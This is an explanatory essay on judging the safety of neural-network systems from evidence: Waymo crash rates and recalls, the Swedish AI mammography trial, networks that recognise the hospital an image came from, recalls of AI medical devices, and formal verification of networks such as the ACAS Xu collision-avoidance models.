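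Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better because no one is inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused damage but no injuries, compared with 55% for occupied cars. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injuries.

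Both comparisons also rely on what companies choose to disclose. No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage. Waymo does, but others publish little or none. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers thought a person might report, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. NHTSA later took action against the company for failing to report that crash fully.

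### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. But its category of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones regardless of fault, contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes in the comparison were fatal. The category omits crashes for which Waymo could not get the police report, although a fatal one would be hard to overlook. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any driverless car in the reports up to the end of 2024, so any fatal Waymo crash in the comparison happened in 2025 or later.

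For human drivers, the IIHS data contain 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles, so a collision between two cars that kills one person counts twice. It cannot be compared with the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from which RAND derived its figure of 275 million miles. At 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's distance.

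| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Upper bound per 100 million miles, 95% confidence | Chance that a fleet with the human rate would have so few |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

With at most one fatal crash, the mileage would support the claim that the taxis have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. With two or three, the best estimate would still be about half the human rate or less, but the evidence would not meet the usual standard. One more fatal crash could therefore change the conclusion, even at the same mileage.

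Even the human rate of 2.2 may be too high for this purpose. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed kill fewer people. If the human rate on the streets Waymo uses were 1.5, a single fatal crash would put the upper bound above it.

The count also depends on fault. If someone else caused every fatal crash, for example by speeding into a taxi waiting at a light, excluding those crashes would lower Waymo's count to zero and its bound to 1.1. But the human rate must then also exclude crashes that the human driver did not cause. According to Waymo, the average crash in police records involves about 1.8 vehicles. If one driver is to blame in each crash, human drivers cause fatal crashes at a rate of roughly 2.2 divided by 1.8, or 1.2, which is only slightly above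 the bound for a perfect record.

The same caution applies to less serious crashes. The IIHS researchers thought that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of its 64 crashes. They did not judge the human drivers' crashes in this way, so there is no human figure to compare with the ten. Insurance claims allow a fairer comparison of fault because insurers examine liability for everyone. Waymo cites a study, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than among human drivers. That distance is much too short to support any conclusion about deaths.

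### Many releases in one total

All of these figures pool every version of Waymo's software. Waymo says that dividing the miles would reduce the comparison's statistical power, and that researchers also pool versions when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the taxis have affected road safety so far. But passengers ride with the current release, and a change in the software makes earlier miles weaker evidence of how safe that release is.

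Successive updates are somewhat reassuring. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the miles up to March 2026, almost the same as three months later. Its figures imply three serious crashes by each date, so the taxis apparently drove about 51 million miles from April to June without another one. By the rule of three, the serious-crash rate for those months was below 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

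Waymo usually replaces a software release long before the release's own record could show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. One release that Waymo began to use widely in mid-September 2025 was off the road by mid-November. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so the release covered about 16 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate.

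That release also had a fault that no crash count revealed.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until Waymo changed a different part of the software.

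According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. The new predictions sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way. An older feature then sent the car forward, past the bus, while the bus's lights were still flashing.

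Neither part was obviously wrong, since moving out of a bus's way is usually good driving and the new predictions may well have been better on average. The failure occurred only when both were combined with a stopped school bus. The more than 100 million miles driven before the new release provided no evidence about this combination, because it did not exist until then.

The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after wide deployment. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on, and Waymo's monitoring detected it. An Atlanta television station showed video of a case from the same day. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car in the video came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, close to children who were getting off. The two descriptions differ in detail, so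 they may concern different cars.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the video. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in its cars passing school buses. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it on the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

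Much of the outside evidence came from Austin, where cameras on school buses record vehicles that fail to stop. By late November, the school district there had documented 19 cases, according to an email to Waymo from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Topka also asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times when children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. In a city without such cameras, fewer people might have noticed the same behaviour.

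### A wrong answer from a remote worker

A later case in Austin looked the same but had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a street with two lanes in each direction. The taxi sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

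In this case, the software had stopped and sent a request for human help, and the person who responded gave the wrong answer. Correcting the feature that gives way to priority vehicles could not have prevented this failure. Waymo's service consists of the network, the rest of the software and the people who assist it, so a test of the driving software alone misses failures caused by those people's mistakes.

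Human drivers did no better on that street. Four passed the bus before the taxi moved, and a fifth followed the taxi. Waymo had claimed in December that its correction made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, but children could still be at risk because human drivers also pass school buses illegally.

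### Whether the correction worked

The same Axios report adds that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more cases in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a past recall had solved the problem. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction.

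A majority of the incidents happened after the correction, but the fleet also drove many more miles in that period. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months and 16 million miles. By the end of March 2026, the fleet had driven roughly 80 million miles since the correction, five times as many. If the rate per mile had not improved, there should have been about five incidents after the correction for each one before it. If the two numbers were about equal, the rate would have fallen by around 80%.

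Outsiders cannot do this calculation properly because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to see the car and report it. The later incidents may also have had several causes, as the January case did. NHTSA's query is still open, and the agency has not yet found that the software fix failed.

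### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's taxis also drove into roadworks on freeways. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in the spring of 2026. Six cars in Phoenix passed signs for a closed ramp, five of them on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding another hazard. A passenger in one of the San Francisco cars said it reached 70 miles per hour in the closed lane, according to The Washington Times (2026).

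Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles to install new software, which was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight and slow the vehicles in uncertain cases. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the recalled vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a taxi tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon ended freeway trips in the rest of the country.

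On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem yet, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, because some cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed that fault before filing. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Hale (2026) gives the same number in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Some coverage gave 3,871, the figure from the earlier recall's filing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane cases.

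Waymo judged the summer's software correction good enough to return to freeways, but within five months it had to leave them again. Despite the second round of failures, the correction may have made closed-lane entries rarer, but nobody can say without the number of freeway miles driven before and after it.

### Few crashes and a new kind of failure

These incidents are consistent with the crash figures. If a taxi passes a stopped school bus or leaves a closed lane without a collision, the crash count does not change. Neither comparison covers the freeway cases, because Waymo and IIHS compared crashes only on other roads.

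The total would probably have looked good even if the school-bus fault had hurt somebody. Suppose the faulty release passed 20 stopped buses in its 16 million miles, with a 1% chance of seriously injuring a child each time. The fault would then have added an expected 0.2 serious crashes. Waymo's usual rate produces just under 0.2 over the same distance, so the fault would have doubled the fleet's rate. Human drivers would have had more than three serious crashes, so the taxis would still have had almost 90% fewer.

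Watching the crash rate would not have revealed the fault either. Waymo's cars have one serious crash in about 90 million miles. Detecting a doubling of that rate with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 million miles, or nearly four years at four million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks because someone had already thought to track how often the cars passed school buses.

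Human drivers make mistakes too, as the five who passed the bus in Austin did. On the evidence so far, I think replacing Waymo's taxis with average drivers would probably cause more injuries on the streets where the taxis have driven most. But the taxis' mistakes are more closely linked than human drivers' are, because every car on the same software release has the same faults. A single set of cones can mislead one taxi after another, as seven drove into closed lanes on one day in May. Such a fault may do little harm for months and then cause several crashes when conditions trigger it.

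Regulators and companies can respond by keeping the cars out of the conditions in which they fail. California barred Waymo from its freeways but let it drive elsewhere. Waymo reported that it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a correction, after its taxis slowed but failed to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026, and the regulator's reply). Austin's school district asked for a similar restriction around school hours. Such limits can remove a known danger quickly, but they make the service less useful and can be set only after someone has discovered the dangerous condition.

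## Clinical trials and hospital use

Waymo's taxis and human drivers make different trips, so analysts had to adjust the human crash figures before comparing the two. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the new system, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Hospitals can test a neural network this way, and the largest such trial in cancer screening took place in Sweden.

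### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. About 106,000 women took part at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's breast X-ray, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the images first went to Transpara, a commercial program. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images.

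*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinics used Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

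| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. If the AI made no difference to detection, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 trials.

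The trial tested a whole screening procedure, of which the network was only one part. At least one radiologist read every examination and could correct the network's mistakes. Software failures kept Transpara from analysing 342 examinations. Those women received the usual care, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group. Counting them this way is right for predicting what happens when a clinic adopts the system, but it does not measure how likely the network itself is to fail.

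### Cancers found after a clear result

On the day of screening, nobody knows which of the women sent home have a cancer that the radiologists missed. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher).

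The trial was designed to test only whether AI-supported screening was no worse, which the researchers defined in advance as ruling out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. They calculated that this would take 100,000 women, and the result narrowly met the standard. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers.

Some coverage overstated the results, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), whose headline presents the reduction as established. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of aggressive types, compared with 59 in the control group, but chance alone could plausibly produce that difference too.

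The detection rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. If all 76 had been about to appear in that time, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared after those two years, or never.

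Detecting a cancer years early can save a life, but screening can also lead to needless treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about this risk. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer.

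### One woman in 10,000

Suppose one woman in 10,000 has an unusual pattern of breast tissue that makes the network rate any cancer as low risk, and that the radiologist then also misses the cancer. About five such women would be in the AI group. Fewer than 1% of the women in that group were diagnosed with cancer at screening or in the next two years, so the expected number of cancers among the five is 0.04. In about 23 out of 24 such trials, none of the five would have cancer, and the fault would not change the results. In the remaining trial, there would probably be one extra missed cancer among about 80.

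False alarms would be almost as hard to notice. If the system raised one for each of the five women, those five would be among roughly 770 false alarms in the AI group, and chance alone can easily change that total by 28 in either direction. Even if a researcher knew which five women to check, five correct results would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

Even a subgroup of more than a thousand people can be too small to test reliably. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 British women. Only 1,132 were recorded as having mixed ethnicity, and 21 of them had cancer. The system detected one fewer of these cancers than the first human reader, which was enough to fail the study's statistical test for being no more than five percentage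 points worse.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that such a comparison requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. At the detection rate of the Swedish AI group, finding 150 cancers would require screening about 23,500 women from the subgroup. If one woman in 10,000 belongs to the subgroup, about 235 million women would have to be screened to include that many.

A larger study may not be randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 463,094 women in Germany, which would include about 46 from the same one-in-10,000 subgroup. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the examinations read with it may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

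It is reasonable to discount such a rare failure when judging whether a screening programme that finds 76 more cancers per 53,000 women does more good than harm on average, as long as the affected group stays rare. But a type of scanner that is rare or absent in a trial may take every image at another hospital. All the Swedish images came from one model of machine, so the trial provides no direct evidence about any other. The trial also collected no data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check those subgroups afterwards.

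### Networks that recognise the hospital

An early study of chest X-rays showed that a network can perform worse at hospitals it was not trained on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new images from the same two places, its AUC was 0.931, meaning it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it about 93% of the time. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, the AUC was 0.815.

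Much of the first score probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861, even if the ranking ignores all signs of pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. The network therefore did about as well in Indiana as at either of the original hospitals, and the combined test had overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

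A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. This shows that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

Zech and colleagues trained new networks on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap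 between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance. Testing only on new images from the original hospitals would have made the network that did worse in Indiana look better.

Newer networks, trained on far more data, still encode which hospital an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten large networks that convert microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers, which smaller programs then use to make predictions. A simple program using the numbers from one of these networks, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83% of the time. The centres are recognisable because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently.

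This signature contributed to wrong answers. De Jong and colleagues also used a program that classifies an image by finding the most similar known images. When it chose the wrong cancer type, the images behind the error came from the same centre as the patient's image more often than the 20% expected by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these images came from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 such networks and found none fully robust to differences between centres. Correcting both the images and the networks' outputs did not remove the problem.

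Additional training can make pathology foundation models less sensitive to staining and scanners. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten of these networks in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They used an index, with a maximum of 1, that is higher when a network groups images by biology instead of by medical centre. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every network improved, including on images from five Dutch centres that were not part of the retraining. The weakest network reached only 0.63 after retraining. The index does not measure how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

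### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

A network can rank patients as well in a new setting as in the old one and still recall too many of them. Google's mammography system scores each examination, and a threshold determines which women it would recall. Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds using historical images, then ran the system at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024 without letting it affect anyone's care.

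At the two services that ran these sites, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and changed the thresholds, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data. A newer scanner model was one likely cause of the high recall rates, because in the earlier data the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on the newer model and 6.3% on the older one.

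The team could see this error quickly because recalls are counted straight away. An error that lowered the recall rate would be harder to recognise, because a lower rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers. In Britain, where screenings are three years apart, the missed cancers could take years to appear.

A new release raises the same difficulty. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen et al., 2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%). This suggests that the new version is at least as good on average. But the two versions could flag different interval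 cancers, just as retrained networks with equal scores failed on different photographs. The comparison also does not show how radiologists would work with the new scores.

### Recalls of medical devices

Some faults become known only when a company has to correct or withdraw a product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, and reported the results in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. They did not separate neural networks from other kinds of AI. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting a recall that covered several devices once for each device. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 to errors in diagnosis or measurement.

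Forty-three percent of these recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. The figure is high partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a late recall. But the risk is still higher at the start after adjusting for this, with about 3.4% of devices first recalled in the first year after clearance, 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

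Nearly all the devices reached the market through a route that does not require a new trial on patients. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

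A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence for this link. It followed 903 devices, again not limited to neural networks, of which 43 had been recalled after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Even a firm link would not prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

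Neither study can give a failure probability, because recall records do not include how often people used each device. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. These companies' devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to discover a fault.

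Recalls are also a poor measure of how well the networks work. Some of the 182 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with the software. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their data may omit corrections of serious network errors. A recall can also happen only after somebody notices a problem. If a network misses a rare kind of tumour, a doctor may diagnose it a year later without connecting it to the earlier scan.

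## Proofs, independent checks and staged release

A recall can correct only faults that somebody has noticed. To reduce the risk from unnoticed faults, engineers can prove that a network never fails within some region of inputs, add a second system that catches its mistakes, or limit its use until they know more about it.

### Bounds for a whole region of inputs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Take a small network that reads two sensors, x₁ and x₂, and sounds an alarm if its score is above 0. It has two hidden units:

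h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.75

Suppose the alarm must sound whenever both readings lie between 0 and 1. A tester can try only some of these pairs. Interval bounds instead follow the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The unit turns negative values into 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
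3. The score is lowest when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which gives −0.25, and highest when h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, which gives 2.75.

The calculation does not yet prove that the score can't fall below 0. The true minimum is 0.75. The bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0, which happens only if both readings are 0, with h₂ = 1, which happens only if x₁ is 1.

Splitting the region removes the problem. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and the score is at least 0.25. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at least 0.5 and the score is again at least 0.25. The alarm therefore sounds for every pair.

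A formula can also serve as a bound. On this region h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and h₂ is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting these gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.25

which is at least 0.25 without any splitting. The formula gives a better result than the plain intervals because it takes into account that both units depend on the same readings.

In a network with many layers, plain intervals usually become too wide to be useful. Splitting every pixel's range is also impractical because it produces too many pieces to check, just as covering the input space would take too many tests. Practical tools therefore combine formulas with a few well-chosen splits.

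### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft equipment. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

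Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice and selects the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

A hidden unit of this kind either passes its value on or outputs 0. Once a checker fixes which case applies to each unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard method can decide whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Reluplex therefore postpones the choice by temporarily letting values contradict each other and repairing them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

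| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the "clear" score stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, undecided for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" never gets the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
| Slower aircraft straight ahead, moving away: never advise "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
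| Four rules for particular situations, such as a strong right turn for a close aircraft on the left | 1 each | All held |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: advise "clear" or weak left | 1 | Failed |

The last failure was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second rule turned out to be acceptable because the rule itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rank "clear" last even when the other aircraft is far away.

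### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding exactly whether any input in a region makes the network break a rule is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because anyone can check a proposed failure by running the network once. "Complete" means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

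The proof turns a famous logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables, says whether it wants each to be true or false, and needs at least one of the three to be as it wants. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each condition it computes

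y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where q is the input x if the condition wants the variable to be true and 1 − x if it wants it to be false. The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The network then adds up all the y values. With n conditions, the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies them all, so asking whether the output can reach n is the same as solving the puzzle. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

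The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-completeness does not depend on that hypothesis, and it implies that a checker can run in time polynomial in the network's size only if P equals NP, which is still an open question. An algorithm can be faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial, such as one that takes 2^√n steps.

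NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases. It does not mean that a particular network is hard to check.

### What the tools can now prove

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, which had 13 tools. In each check, a tool has a limited time to either prove that a network follows a rule or find an input that breaks it.

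The collision-avoidance networks no longer challenge verification tools. In 2017, Reluplex needed about ten days of computing to settle 166 checks and ran out of time on five. The 2026 competition had 186 checks and a total time limit of six hours. Three tools settled them all, proving 139 and refuting 47.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. It uses formulas as bounds and splits regions where necessary. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training, mainly weights). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules about VGG16. These rules allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture.

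A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, because a small region of inputs is much easier to check than a large one. The competition's vision transformers, which are distantly related to today's language models, had only about 70,000 parameters. The winner proved 123 of the 200 rules about them. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, it refuted 36 of 45 rules and could not decide the other nine. Refutations are also useful because each supplies an exact input that makes the network fail, which a field trial's failure rate does not.

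The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94, and the winner gave one. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the input that supposedly breaks the rule, so they can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

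A tool called Act reported proofs of all 200 rules about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. Rounding can also undermine proofs, because many tools treat arithmetic as exact, while a real network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

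### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specified rule and input region. The rule for an aircraft approaching from straight ahead applies to distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, nearly head-on paths and high speeds. That region is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space by volume, though it is much more important than most. The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct, and it does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

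Engineers could write these rules because each input has a plain meaning, such as a distance or a speed. Nobody can write a similar rule for all pictures of pedestrians. Image checks therefore usually start from one labelled picture and test whether small changes can alter the network's answer. One network in the competition classified 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The winning tool could prove that the network's answer stays correct for 66% of the photographs if every colour value changes by up to two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

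Such proofs do not cover a new photograph. They also would not help with the digit reader that fails on barred sevens, because drawing a bar through a seven changes some pixels far more than the proofs allow.

Another approach describes pictures with fewer variables. In one set of checks, an image generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can treat the two as one network with five inputs and check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winning tool proved eight of the set's 21 rules and refuted 12. Such a proof covers every picture that the generator can draw from the chosen range of inputs, but no others.

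Proofs can establish more about some control systems. One set of checks covers systems with two to six variables. Each check uses a mathematical model of how the system moves to determine whether a controller keeps it within its safety limits from every starting point in a bounded region. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof does not apply to it.

### Proving a low failure rate

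In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of robots and driverless cars prove that the residual risk, meaning the failure probability p, is below a threshold θ, then improve the system and lower θ step by step. They consider it impractical to prove that such systems never fail. Their example thresholds are 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects.

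The goal is sensible, since a system can be worth using even if it sometimes fails. But a proof about p requires the operating distribution, which nobody knows exactly for city traffic. He and colleagues criticise simulation because it can understate the risk when the simulated world differs from the real one, and a proof based on a model of traffic has the same weakness. If developers sample real scenarios instead, the rule of three applies again, and they need billions of trials without a failure.

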